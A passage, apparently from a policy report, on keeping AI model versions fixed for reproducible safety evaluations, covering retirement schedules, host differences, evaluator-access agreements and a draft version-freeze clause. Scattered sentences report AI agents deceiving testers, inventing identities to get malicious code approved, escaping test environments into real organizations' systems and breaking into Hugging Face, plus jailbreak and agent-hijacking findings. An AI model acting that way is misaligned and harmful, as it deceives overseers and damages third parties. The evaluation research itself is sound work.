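and the average of *k* runs varies by SD/√k. A question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, adds nothing to the sum. If 50 questions out of 200 are coin flips and the model is consistent on the rest, the standard deviation is about 1.8 percentage points for one run and 0.8 for the average of five. So the evaluator can recover much of the lost precision, at five times the cost. There is also something to be said for the default settings, since most customers use them and a score at temperature zero describes a slightly different product.

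Other settings are still available, and an evaluator should state them explicitly because the defaults change. Reasoning effort, for example, controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. OpenAI set it to medium by default for GPT-5, to none for GPT-5.1 and to medium again for GPT-5.5. Anyone who compared GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 using the default effort was comparing a model that reasoned before answering with one that didn't. The evaluator should also specify the system prompt, the tools and the maximum answer length in each request, and record them.

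It is safest to keep all of this on the evaluator's own computers. OpenAI used to store prompts for customers and run a hosted testing service called Evals, and its *Deprecations* gives 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for both. An evaluator who kept the only copy of a test there would have lost the test even if the model was still available.

GPT-6 Astra adds a new kind of missing data. During some agent tasks, OpenAI runs checks for misaligned behaviour that can stop a conversation for review. Stopped conversations need their own category in the results, because counting them as refusals or failures to solve the task attributes the effect of OpenAI's monitoring to the model.

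### Choosing one host

Abraham and Bucknall documented three ways in which hosts of the same model differ: retirement dates, content filters and numerical precision.

Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. The Canadian developer Cohere withdrew the March 2024 version of its Command R model on 15 September 2025, and Bedrock served it for about eleven more months, until 19 August 2026. A partner can therefore give a replication team extra time if the original study ran on that partner's service.

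Microsoft's Azure filters content by default when it serves OpenAI's GPT-5 models, and OpenAI's own API does not apply that filter. An evaluator who measures how often GPT-5 produces harmful text on Azure is therefore testing the model and Microsoft's filter together. The result may make the model look safer than it is for customers who use OpenAI's API.

Numerical precision is the number of bits a host uses for each of a model's weights. Hosts that compress a model use fewer bits, which slightly alters the calculations and can change some answers. Together AI discloses that it serves gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in MXFP4, a format that uses about four bits per weight. Groq serves the same model without disclosing its precision. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published the precision of individual models. Replicate is also a good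 option for open models because it labels each deployment with a hash of its contents and keeps older versions available under their own hashes.

Amazon and Google each offer Claude through two services, so naming the host doesn't identify the service. Amazon sells Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic sets the retirement dates, and through Bedrock, where Amazon sets them. According to AWS's *Available models*, Claude Platform on AWS uses the same identifiers as Anthropic. On Bedrock, the identifier for Claude Opus 4.6 is anthropic.claude-opus-4-6-v1. Google Cloud likewise has one Claude service managed by Anthropic and another managed by Google, each with its own retirement schedule. A replicator can't tell which service was used from a methods section that reads "we used Claude on AWS", but can often tell from the exact identifier, including any prefixes.

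The best host is usually the one used by the people the claim is about. For a claim about the model in general, the developer's own API is the natural choice, because a partner may have added its own filters.

### How much notice providers give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. For image models and specialised variants, such as its Codex programming models, the minimum is three months. It may retire a model with "preview" in its name with as little as two weeks' notice. OpenAI reserves the right to retire models sooner if safety or compliance requires it.

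OpenAI has not always given six months' notice. It did for GPT-5, from 11 June to 11 December 2026. But on 14 October 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4.1 and two GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027, only three months later, and gave no reason. None of these looks like a preview or a specialised variant. Until OpenAI explains the exception, it is safer to plan for three months' notice.

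Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before it retires a model. It also publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire each active model, typically a year after release. For Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, that date is 9 November 2027. Anthropic describes these dates as tentative, and they are minimums. The date for Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on 15 October 2026, and the model was still active in early December, but after 15 October its users could rely only on the 60 days' notice.

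Anthropic promised more in an older version of the same page, *Model Deprecations*. It gave each new model a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year ahead and promised at least six months' notice. Only the little-used Claude 1 family had a 60-day period. The old page is undated, but it almost certainly describes the policy of autumn 2024, because its newest entry is from 4 September 2024 and it omits the Claude 3.5 models of that October.

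Anthropic's record of retirements shows that its notice periods had become shorter in practice by mid-August 2025. It gave six months' notice for Claude 2 in January 2025 and slightly more than six for Claude Opus 3 on 30 June 2025, but only 76 days for Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 13 August 2025. Every notice since December 2025 has been between 60 and 62 days. The promise of a year's availability has weakened only in its wording, from "guaranteed" to "tentative". All the dated models that Anthropic has retired lasted at least twelve months, counting from the dates in their identifiers.

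Google's notice periods vary most. On Google Cloud, Google announces a stable model's retirement date after it has released the next stable version. In the Gemini API, users of Gemini 2.0 Flash had 103 days between the announcement in February 2026 and the shutdown in June. Users of Gemini 2.5 had less notice. On 18 September 2026, Google restricted the 2.5 models to customers who had used them before, but said the models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. Six weeks later, according to Releasebot, it deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it began redirecting requests for them on 1 December.

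| Model | Announcement | End of access | Days of notice | Later requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 | Fail |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 | Fail |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 | Fail |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 14 | Go to Gemini 4 Carbon |
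| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 0 | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |

Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026 as its most capable model. Nine weeks later, requests using that name will go to a different model. Customers may hardly notice, since the price and request format will stay the same, but anyone who uses the name to repeat a safety evaluation of Argon will be testing the wrong model.

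Restrictions on new customers further shorten a model's useful life. Google blocks new access to a stable model on Google Cloud one month before retiring it, and the September restriction on Gemini 2.5 had no end date. An independent replication team is quite likely to be a new customer, so it could be shut out of a model that the original evaluators can still use.

### A calendar for one study

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an example of how quickly the time before a model's retirement can pass. Suppose a research group spends three months obtaining funding and preparing its tests, three months taking measurements, and six months waiting for peer review.

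| Months after release | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 September 2025 | Anthropic releases the snapshot |
| 3 | Late December 2025 | The group starts measuring |
| 6 | Late March 2026 | Measurement ends and review begins |
| 12 | Late September 2026 | The paper appears; Anthropic deprecates the model on 30 September |
| 14 | 30 November 2026 | Anthropic retires the model |

The paper and the deprecation notice arrive almost together. Other researchers then have two months to read the paper, obtain the materials, find the money and repeat the measurements. In general, if a model is available for L months, and the group starts in month s, measures for m months and spends r months in review, the time left for replication is

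R = L − (s + m + r)

which here is 14 − (3 + 3 + 6) = 2. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly twelve months from its snapshot date, so the same study would have left no time at all. GPT-5, with about sixteen months, would have left four. Gemini 3.7 Flash was gone before the group could have started.

A group can't know L in advance, but it can work out the earliest retirement date that the provider's policy allows. Let F be the month before which the provider says it won't retire the model, and N the notice period in months. If the provider has announced nothing by month t, the earliest possible retirement is in month

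max(F, t + N)

For Sonnet 4.5 in month 3, with F = 12 and N = 2, this gives month 12. Anthropic's policy therefore guaranteed access long enough for the group's own work but not for a replication, and the group could not have counted on the two extra months it got. OpenAI promises notice but states no minimum lifetime, so in month 3 its customers can count on access until month 9 if the six-month rule holds, but only until month 6 if they get three months' notice. The group finishes measuring in month 6, so the shorter notice would leave no time to repeat a run that went wrong.

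The lifetimes of OpenAI's snapshots also seem to be getting shorter. Of the two GPT-4 snapshots in the dispute about prime numbers, OpenAI kept the March 2023 one until March 2026 and scheduled the June 2023 one for retirement on 23 October 2026, giving each at least three years. GPT-4.1 will have lasted 21 months and GPT-5 will have lasted 16. OpenAI plans to retire the small model GPT-5.4 nano, whose snapshot dates from March 2026, on 1 April 2027, after little more than a year. This is a small sample, and OpenAI may have kept GPT-4 for so long because many customers depended on it. Still, a group planning a study today should expect a snapshot to last closer to one year than three.

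Peer review takes most of the time in this calendar, and evaluators can't do much to speed it up, but they can avoid waiting for it. If the group hands its prompts and code to a second team when measurement ends in month 6, that team has eight months with Sonnet 4.5 instead of two. The group can also build and debug its tests on the previous model, so it is ready to measure soon after the new one comes out.

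Someone also has to watch for the retirement notice. Anthropic and OpenAI email customers who are actively using a model, so a group that stopped using it months ago may miss the email while its paper is still under review. OpenAI's list of models includes an optional shutdown_date field, which a short script can check every day. For models without such a field, checking the provider's deprecation page regularly is enough.

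### Ten of fifteen models gone

Sarkar's self-audit, published in September 2026, shows what happens to a study without this planning, or when the host withdraws models sooner than anyone would have planned for. Between 30 May and 11 June 2026, Sarkar used one commercial host of open models to measure how consistently models extracted the structure of prompts. On 17 August, Sarkar sent new requests for all fifteen models named in the study, and ten were no longer available.

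The host had withdrawn three of the ten models on 16 June, five days after the last measurement, and the other seven on 15 July. Those seven included four of the eight models in the study's ranking, one of which was Gemma 3 12B, which had come second. The host's error messages gave a retirement date and a reference number for each withdrawn model, so a temporary fault could not explain the failures.

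The withdrawals also limited Sarkar's follow-up. The original prompts mostly had their structure marked, so a second round tested whether models would be as consistent on prompts without any marks. Sarkar tested eleven models that the host still offered, but only four had been in the original ranking. Those four ranked similarly in both rounds, with a rank correlation of 0.80, but with so few models a correlation that high could easily arise by chance (p = 0.20).

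One study on one host can't show how often this happens elsewhere, and Sarkar had tried four of the ten lost models only as substitutes. The models were open, so someone may still be able to run the weights on another service or their own computers. But that would test the same weights in a different serving configuration, so a disagreement with the original ranking would be hard to interpret.

Much of the work survived because Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs along with the summary tables. Anyone can use the outputs to recompute how the models' answers varied and how often they were correct, without sending new requests. Sarkar estimates that half of the paper would have been impossible to check without them, and advises evaluators of hosted models to treat the raw output of every run as the main product of the study.

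## Agreeing research access that holds the version fixed

A provider's retirement policy applies equally to all customers, so an evaluator who needs a model for longer than the policy allows, or a checkpoint that was never on sale, has to make a separate agreement with the developer. Several such agreements became public in October and November 2026. Their published terms are fairly detailed about what evaluators may see and publish, but vague about whether the model will stay the same.

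### Structured access and what researchers asked for

Structured access, a term Toby Shevlane defined in 2022, means controlled use of a model through an interface and rules, without handing over the weights. In his definition, the controls can be technical or bureaucratic, and they are meant to stop people from using the system harmfully, even by accident, and from escaping the restrictions by modifying or copying it. These controls protect the system from the user. An evaluator also needs protection from changes by the developer, which the definition doesn't include.

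To find out what kinds of access safety researchers need, Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, recorded how researchers had accessed the models studied in 66 papers. The sample consisted of papers published since 2020 by five AI organizations and relevant papers that cited them. In 32 papers, the researchers' own organization had built the model. Another 22 used open models, six used only an API, and six used a mixture. Five of the six API-only papers were evaluations, which suggests that evaluators depend on providers' promises more than other safety researchers do. The numbers are small, though, and 30 of the papers came from the five organizations' own publications.

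Bucknall and Trager interviewed twelve researchers. Seven said that access largely decided which projects they took on. Eight complained that APIs lacked basic information, including which model was answering. Without such information, researchers can misinterpret a model's behaviour. In one case from the literature, a writer attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned from several sources that the model had never had that training.

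Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build "research APIs" with features that ordinary customers don't get. One is "version stability and back-compatibility", which keeps a model available to researchers after newer ones come out, so they can repeat old experiments and compare old models with new ones. They report that researchers want this, but the evidence for it is thinner than for their other recommendations. None of their seven interview themes is about stability, and their detailed classification of access has no entry for how long access lasts.

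*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a review supported by the Mozilla Foundation, examined six developers and concluded that most did not offer clear enough versioning or stable enough models for reproducible research. But Google published stable versions of Gemini with discontinuation dates, and Cohere explained how to see which version was running. The filters around a model can also change quickly, and the review asked for these to be stable too. OpenAI's image generator Dall-E and Google's Gemini, for example, had both used a filter that added text to users' prompts so that pictures of people would be more diverse.

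Versioned or dated identifiers have since become standard among the companies that Abraham and Bucknall surveyed, but promises about filters have not. Anthropic's promise of a fixed snapshot still does not cover its safety classifiers.

### Four ways to hold a version, and their costs

A developer can run a dedicated research interface with its own list of models for approved users. Bucknall and Trager note that it could share the commercial API's back end or run as a separate service. Sharing is cheaper, but changes to the shared routing or sampling software also affect researchers. A separate service can stay unchanged while the commercial one changes, but the developer has to staff, secure and pay for it, and it gives attackers another way in.

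Researchers using a separate research API also may not be testing the same model that customers use. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that a company might offer a slightly different model through the research API, and advise anyone evaluating the safety of a deployed model to use the ordinary commercial interface. An evaluator who needs both a fixed version and results that apply to the model customers use can send the same questions through both interfaces at the start of the study and publish any difference.

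A reserved deployment gives one evaluator a set of servers loaded with one serving configuration. It holds more of the system fixed than a shared interface can, because nobody else's needs force a change. Its main cost is idle hardware. Suppose a model needs 32 chips that would otherwise earn $3 an hour each. Reserving them for 13 weeks costs

32 × $3 × 24 × 91 ≈ $210,000

even if the evaluator uses them for only a few hours a day. Loading the same configuration for two separate weeks, one for the main tests and one for repeats, would cost about $32,000. Evaluators who can prepare their tests elsewhere and work in short bursts are therefore asking for much less.

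Under supervised access on the developer's premises, evaluators work on company devices and the weights never leave the company. This makes deeper access easier to allow, but takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues list measures from other industries, such as screening visitors, escorting them, issuing accounts that expire and logging what they open. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation, and following a common standard so that the two sides spend less time negotiating terms. Even with evaluators on site, the developer has to set aside a saved checkpoint and the software that runs it, because versions change especially often where engineers are developing the next model.

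A written extension lets named evaluators keep using a model after its public retirement. The developer spends almost nothing to sign one, but must later pay engineers to make the old model run on newer software and chips. Preserving the weights is necessary for this but not enough. The developer can limit the cost by promising to bring the model back on request for a few weeks, instead of running it continuously for a year.

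Any of these arrangements can also raise security objections, which may be strong enough to rule it out for the most sensitive models.

### Deep access to a moving target

Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels in January 2026, mainly so that companies, evaluators and policymakers could briefly describe the access an evaluator had received. Each level includes everything in the previous one.

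| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, including checkpoints and a helpful-only version; read its reasoning; switch filters on and off | System prompt, topics covered in training, details of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tune it, change how it samples, see log probabilities and the filters' responses | Sampling settings, tool configurations, how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
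| AL3 | Read and alter its internal activity, train it towards a goal the evaluator defines | Full internal test reports, detailed contents of the training data | More than 20 business days |

They think companies can provide AL2 access today. AL3 is more experimental, because when they wrote, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried such access on a closed model.

The paper measures time on a separate scale, from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they tend to find only the obvious problems.

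None of the three levels requires the version to stay the same. Charnock and colleagues say that independent replication needs sustained access to one model after newer versions have replaced it, and that such access makes it harder for a developer to publish only its best runs. But their tables don't include version stability, so an evaluator could receive everything in AL3 for a model that changes every week.

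Longer access even makes a change during the study more likely, as they acknowledge: a model may change so much in 20 business days that the tested version no longer resembles the released one. As a rough guide, suppose changes arrive at random at a rate of λ per year. The chance of at least one change in a window of t years is

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

GPT-4o received about five major updates a year in ChatGPT. At that rate, a four-week evaluation window has a 32% chance of containing at least one update, and a twelve-week window has a 68% chance. An evaluator who negotiates for more time should also negotiate for a fixed version, because otherwise the model may change during the extra weeks and the results would cover two different systems.

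Depth and stability can occur in any combination:

| | Version fixed | Version may change |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow access | A dated snapshot on a public API | A consumer chatbot |
| Deep access | A saved checkpoint on reserved servers, with its internal activity visible | A live training run, watched from inside the company |

The testing of GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 shows how changing a model can make even a well-placed evaluator's results out of date. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a single attack that got harmful cybersecurity answers to all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI says it then fixed the problem and that its own external testing campaigns confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports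 that the institute could not properly test the final configuration. Its finding applied to an earlier configuration, and the public had only OpenAI's word that the released one was better.

In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors both early checkpoints of o3 and the final launch candidates.

A changing system is sometimes the right thing to study. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, because the report was about the companies rather than any one release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint come too late for some risks, since a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company months before release.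 It cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Apollo therefore wants outsiders to study whole training runs, including intermediate checkpoints and the rewards used in training. This requires keeping more fixed versions. For example, to show that a model grew more deceptive between the tenth and fortieth checkpoints, evaluators need both checkpoints to be saved, labelled and still available if someone questions the result.

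### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in late 2026

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. Those in the third have similar publication rights and also get access like an employee's.

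METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. SecureBio, in the first tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. A document is a stable thing to review, but SecureBio would still need the right model version to check the results in it.

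The tiers, as Reuters describes them, cover information and publication. They don't specify which checkpoint METR will test or how long Anthropic will keep it. METR's staff can presumably find out which version they are using. METR also told Reuters that its report would describe "the scope, access, and other limitations" of the work, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The report should help readers identify the version, but it doesn't ensure that anyone can use that version again.

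OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", with model checkpoints first on the list. The four agreements differ considerably in what they say about models:

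| Evaluator | Models and checkpoints | Announced length |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Relevant checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | None reported |
| Apollo Research | Selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints | Four months |
| Transluce | A handful of models, at least one of them internal | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | Internal models, during training runs | None reported |

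The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's terms for giving METR access to a reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers or actions. The terms include sampling from checkpoints and reading the run's training records and the alerts from OpenAI's monitors. Of the four descriptions, this one comes closest to identifying a fixed object, because a single run has a definite list of checkpoints and its training records won't change when OpenAI updates something else. However, access to the checkpoints doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will keep them after METR's report comes out.

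Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will examine OpenAI's models throughout training, testing and internal use. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that they can query intermediate checkpoints, but only within agreed claims, specific models and evaluation periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. Technical infeasibility might well cover a checkpoint that no longer runs on current software, so Apollo has reason to ask in advance which checkpoints OpenAI will keep working.

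Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed public account of the terms. Transluce will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, read models' unedited reasoning and run some of its own tests. It can ask for more access and will publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined. It takes no payment and can raise disagreements with the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce doesn't mention whether the models will stay unchanged during the six-week pilot, or whether it can return to them for the larger assessment both sides intend to hold in early 2027. Without the same versions, Transluce could not tell whether a different result in 2027 came from better tests or from a different model.

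Transluce can't publish results about internal models, so the public part of its report will cover only released ones. This hides what may be the most important findings from everyone except the committee. But outsiders will be able to repeat the public tests if the report gives exact snapshot identifiers and OpenAI hasn't yet retired the models.

### The argument over independence

In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Critics said the November agreements fell well short of that. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluation team and chooses which employees they may speak to, and that it gave the four organizations very different terms. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers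 worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for evaluations of this kind and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models. Standards are indeed lacking, but that is a weak defence of these limits, since Anthropic had offered METR broader access a month earlier. Anthropic also chooses its own evaluators, so one of the same objections applies to it.

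Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that in early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had taken the full scope of the evaluation to mean part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, that it covered the company's largest training run so far, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't yet tell who is right.

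Identifying a version precisely is not enough if it is the wrong version for the claim being tested. One of Apollo's tasks is to assess whether OpenAI's models have attempted to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. Even access to every checkpoint from one training run can't answer that question, because OpenAI's staff also use other models. Nightingale predicts that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

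Independence also matters when choosing which versions to test. If the developer picks which checkpoints to share, it can leave out the troublesome ones, deliberately or not. It is better to give evaluators the full list and let them choose at random. Suppose a run has 200 saved checkpoints, ten of which behave badly in ways the tests would reveal. A random selection of 20 has about a 66% chance of including at least one of the ten, whereas a developer choosing 20 could leave out all ten.

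### The EU Code of Practice and AEF-1

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, says that signatories should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues think their three access levels match the Code's three standards: AL1 is "best practice", AL2 is "the state of the art" and AL3 is "more innovative". They acknowledge that others may read the Code differently.

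The Code is more definite about time. miclchen quotes Appendix 3.4, which calls a period of at least 20 business days "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Charnock and colleagues sometimes describe this as a requirement, but the quoted wording allows exceptions. It also doesn't tie the 20 days to one version, so a developer could supply three checkpoints in succession and still provide 20 days.

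The Code does address versions and changes elsewhere. Under Measure 3.5, signatories support monitoring after release by giving outside evaluators access to the versions with the fewest safety mitigations. Under Measure 4.1, as summarized in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, developers are to leave a safety margin for changes and uncertainties when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. That margin may protect the public if the model changes a little after testing, but it doesn't help an evaluator repeat the test.

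AEF-1 is a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It requires enough technical access to assess the characteristics under study, and says that at least 20 business days are often necessary for substantially new systems. An evaluator could reasonably argue that "sufficient" access to a characteristic that varies between versions must include a fixed version. The developer could dispute that reading, so the agreement should explicitly require a fixed version. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, which should at least make any version changes visible to readers.

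In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to report the exact configuration they tested. But only OpenAI can keep that configuration unchanged, and it does not commit to doing so in the playbook.

### A model version clause

The clause below fills this gap for a twelve-week study of a released model, starting on Monday 11 January 2027. The model's name is invented, and the dates are a starting point for negotiation.

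1. Identifier. The developer will give the evaluator access to the snapshot example-1-2026-12-14. By 4 January 2027 it will send the evaluator a hash of the weights and a dated list of everything else in the serving configuration.
2. Frozen components. From 11 January, the developer will not change the weights, tokenizer, system prompt, filters, tools, default settings, sampling software or numerical precision used for the evaluator's requests. It may replace faulty hardware with hardware of the same type.
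3. Emergency changes. The developer may change a frozen component only to close a security hole, obey a legal order or stop serious harm, and only if isolating the evaluator's deployment would not be enough.
4. Notice. Within 24 hours of an emergency change, the developer will tell the evaluator when it happened, what changed and why. If the developer announces the model's public retirement, it will tell the evaluator the same day.
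5. Access window. Access will last until 2 April 2027, even if the developer updates or retires the public model before then.
6. Replication period. From 5 April 2027 to 31 March 2028, the developer will restore the same configuration on ten business days' notice, for up to 20 business days in total. The evaluator or a second team may use it. The developer may reject a second team only for security reasons or a conflict of interest.
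7. Remedy. If a frozen component changes during the access window, the developer will restore the earlier configuration within five business days and add the lost days to the window. If it can't, it will extend the window by the time already used and supply free computation to repeat the affected tests. In either case, the evaluator may publish the date and nature of the change.

The clause freezes only the evaluator's copy of the system. If the developer discovers a new jailbreak during the evaluation, it can patch the public product the same day while the evaluator continues testing the unpatched version on separate servers. Without this separation, few developers could responsibly agree to freeze their filters for twelve weeks.

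The agreement still needs the emergency exception, because some faults affect the isolated copy too. Suppose the developer has to patch a security hole in the sampling software at noon on Tuesday 16 February. It must notify the evaluator by noon on Wednesday and restore the earlier behaviour by 23 February. If the evaluator loses five working days, the end of the access window moves from 2 April to 9 April. If the developer cannot restore the earlier behaviour, the evaluator gets about five more weeks, enough to redo the work it had finished before the patch.

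The hash in item 1 commits the developer to one weights file. The evaluator can't use it to check the weights, because they stay on the developer's computers, but a later inspector with access to the file, or secure hardware that reports what it is running, could expose a substitution.

The replication period allows six months for peer review after the measurements end, and another six for a second team to read the paper and repeat the work. It is also the item a developer is most likely to resist. The limit of 20 business days keeps the computing cost modest, but someone must keep the old software working for a year.

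For a study of a model in development, the clause needs two changes. Item 1 should list every checkpoint that the evaluator may request, and the developer should agree not to delete any of them before the replication period ends. The clause should also give the evaluator access to the launch configuration as soon as it exists, for at least ten business days, which would have let the UK institute check the repair to GPT-5.5. If that would delay the launch, testing can continue afterwards, provided the developer's announcement doesn't present the earlier results as results for the final version.

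Small research groups may lack the bargaining power to get all seven items. They should insist on the identifier, the notice of changes and the right to publish those changes, which require very little from a developer. With those three, researchers will know about any change if the developer keeps its word, though the change can still spoil a study.

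## Holding sensitive models fixed within security limits

A developer may reject a clause like this because it thinks long-lived outside access is unsafe. Some of its reasons concern keeping a version unchanged, while others apply to any outside access, however brief. A developer that already gives evaluators access has accepted the second kind of risk, so only the added risk of keeping the version fixed can justify refusing to do so.

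### What a fixed version adds to the risk

Every version a developer serves needs weights on connected machines, software that someone updates and accounts that someone watches. Suppose each separately hosted version has an independent chance p of a breach in a given year. The chance of at least one breach among n versions is then

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, an invented figure, one version carries a 1% risk and ten carry nearly 10%. Versions that share servers add less risk, because one breach would probably expose them all. Fixing versions creates this added risk, since a developer that moved every evaluator to the newest model would have no extra versions to defend. Much more of the risk comes from serving old versions than from storing them. An encrypted copy on a disconnected disk gives an attacker few ways to steal the model, and under the replication terms above, the model would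 be online for at most 20 business days a year.

An older model held fixed for a study also keeps its weaknesses, so it is easier to break than newer ones. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, but needed several hours for later generations of models. The added risk is limited because an old model is also less capable than its successors, and attackers can soon download something similar. In cybersecurity, open-weight models trail the best models by four to six months, according to an estimate by Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

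Versions without safeguards are dangerous whether or not they are held fixed. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. The known incidents of 2026, however, were accidents. In August, The Indian Express reported that agents running on non-public versions of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had acted deceptively during AISI's cybersecurity tests. One agent invented online identities to persuade a person to approve malicious code. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three in which a model escaped a third party's test environment and entered a real organization's systems.

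Three in 141,000 is a low rate, but more tests mean more chances of an accident. Keeping a model version fixed increases this risk only by allowing more tests. It also helps investigators afterwards, because they need the same agent to find out why it misbehaved.

Deeper access can expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators could infer a model's size and parts of its architecture from log probabilities, and that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how between them. Neither risk requires a fixed version. A fixed version matters a little more for distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers, because the copier needs a great many answers and would presumably prefer them all to come from one model. Limiting the number of requests removes most of this risk.

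Finally, someone may break into the evaluator's systems, which can hold passwords, successful attacks and thousands of dangerous answers. AISI tested its own systems in April 2026 by placing an AI agent in a sealed-off part of its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. AISI is the best-funded government body of its kind, so a small nonprofit is unlikely to be better protected. Longer access keeps the passwords valid for longer, but the stored attacks and answers would remain even after a one-week study.

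So only the first two risks come mainly from keeping a version fixed. A developer can reduce both by storing the version offline between periods of use.

### Frozen filters and urgent patches

The hardest disagreement is over safety filters. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents to create an attack that worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken remote control of the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites they had logged into.

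OpenAI could not have left that hole open for twelve weeks to keep the agent unchanged for a study. But after the repair, a group measuring how often attacks on the agent succeed would have been measuring a different product. A developer that delays a repair can also lose its market. The US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 after officials learned of a jailbreak, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells a *Financial Times* report.

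The developer has a duty to patch the service that the public uses. It decides separately how to handle the evaluator's access, and it has three options.

The option that takes the least work is to freeze the weights, let the filters change and log every change. The evaluator's requests go through the same filters as everyone else's, and each response includes a code for the filter version. This is enough for studying what the model can do if the evaluator can switch the filters off or see the answer before the filter acts on it. In a study of the safeguards, however, a filter change partway through splits the sample. If 10% of attacks succeed, 600 attempts on one version give a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, but a patch halfway through leaves 300 attempts on each version and raises the standard error for each to 1.7 points.

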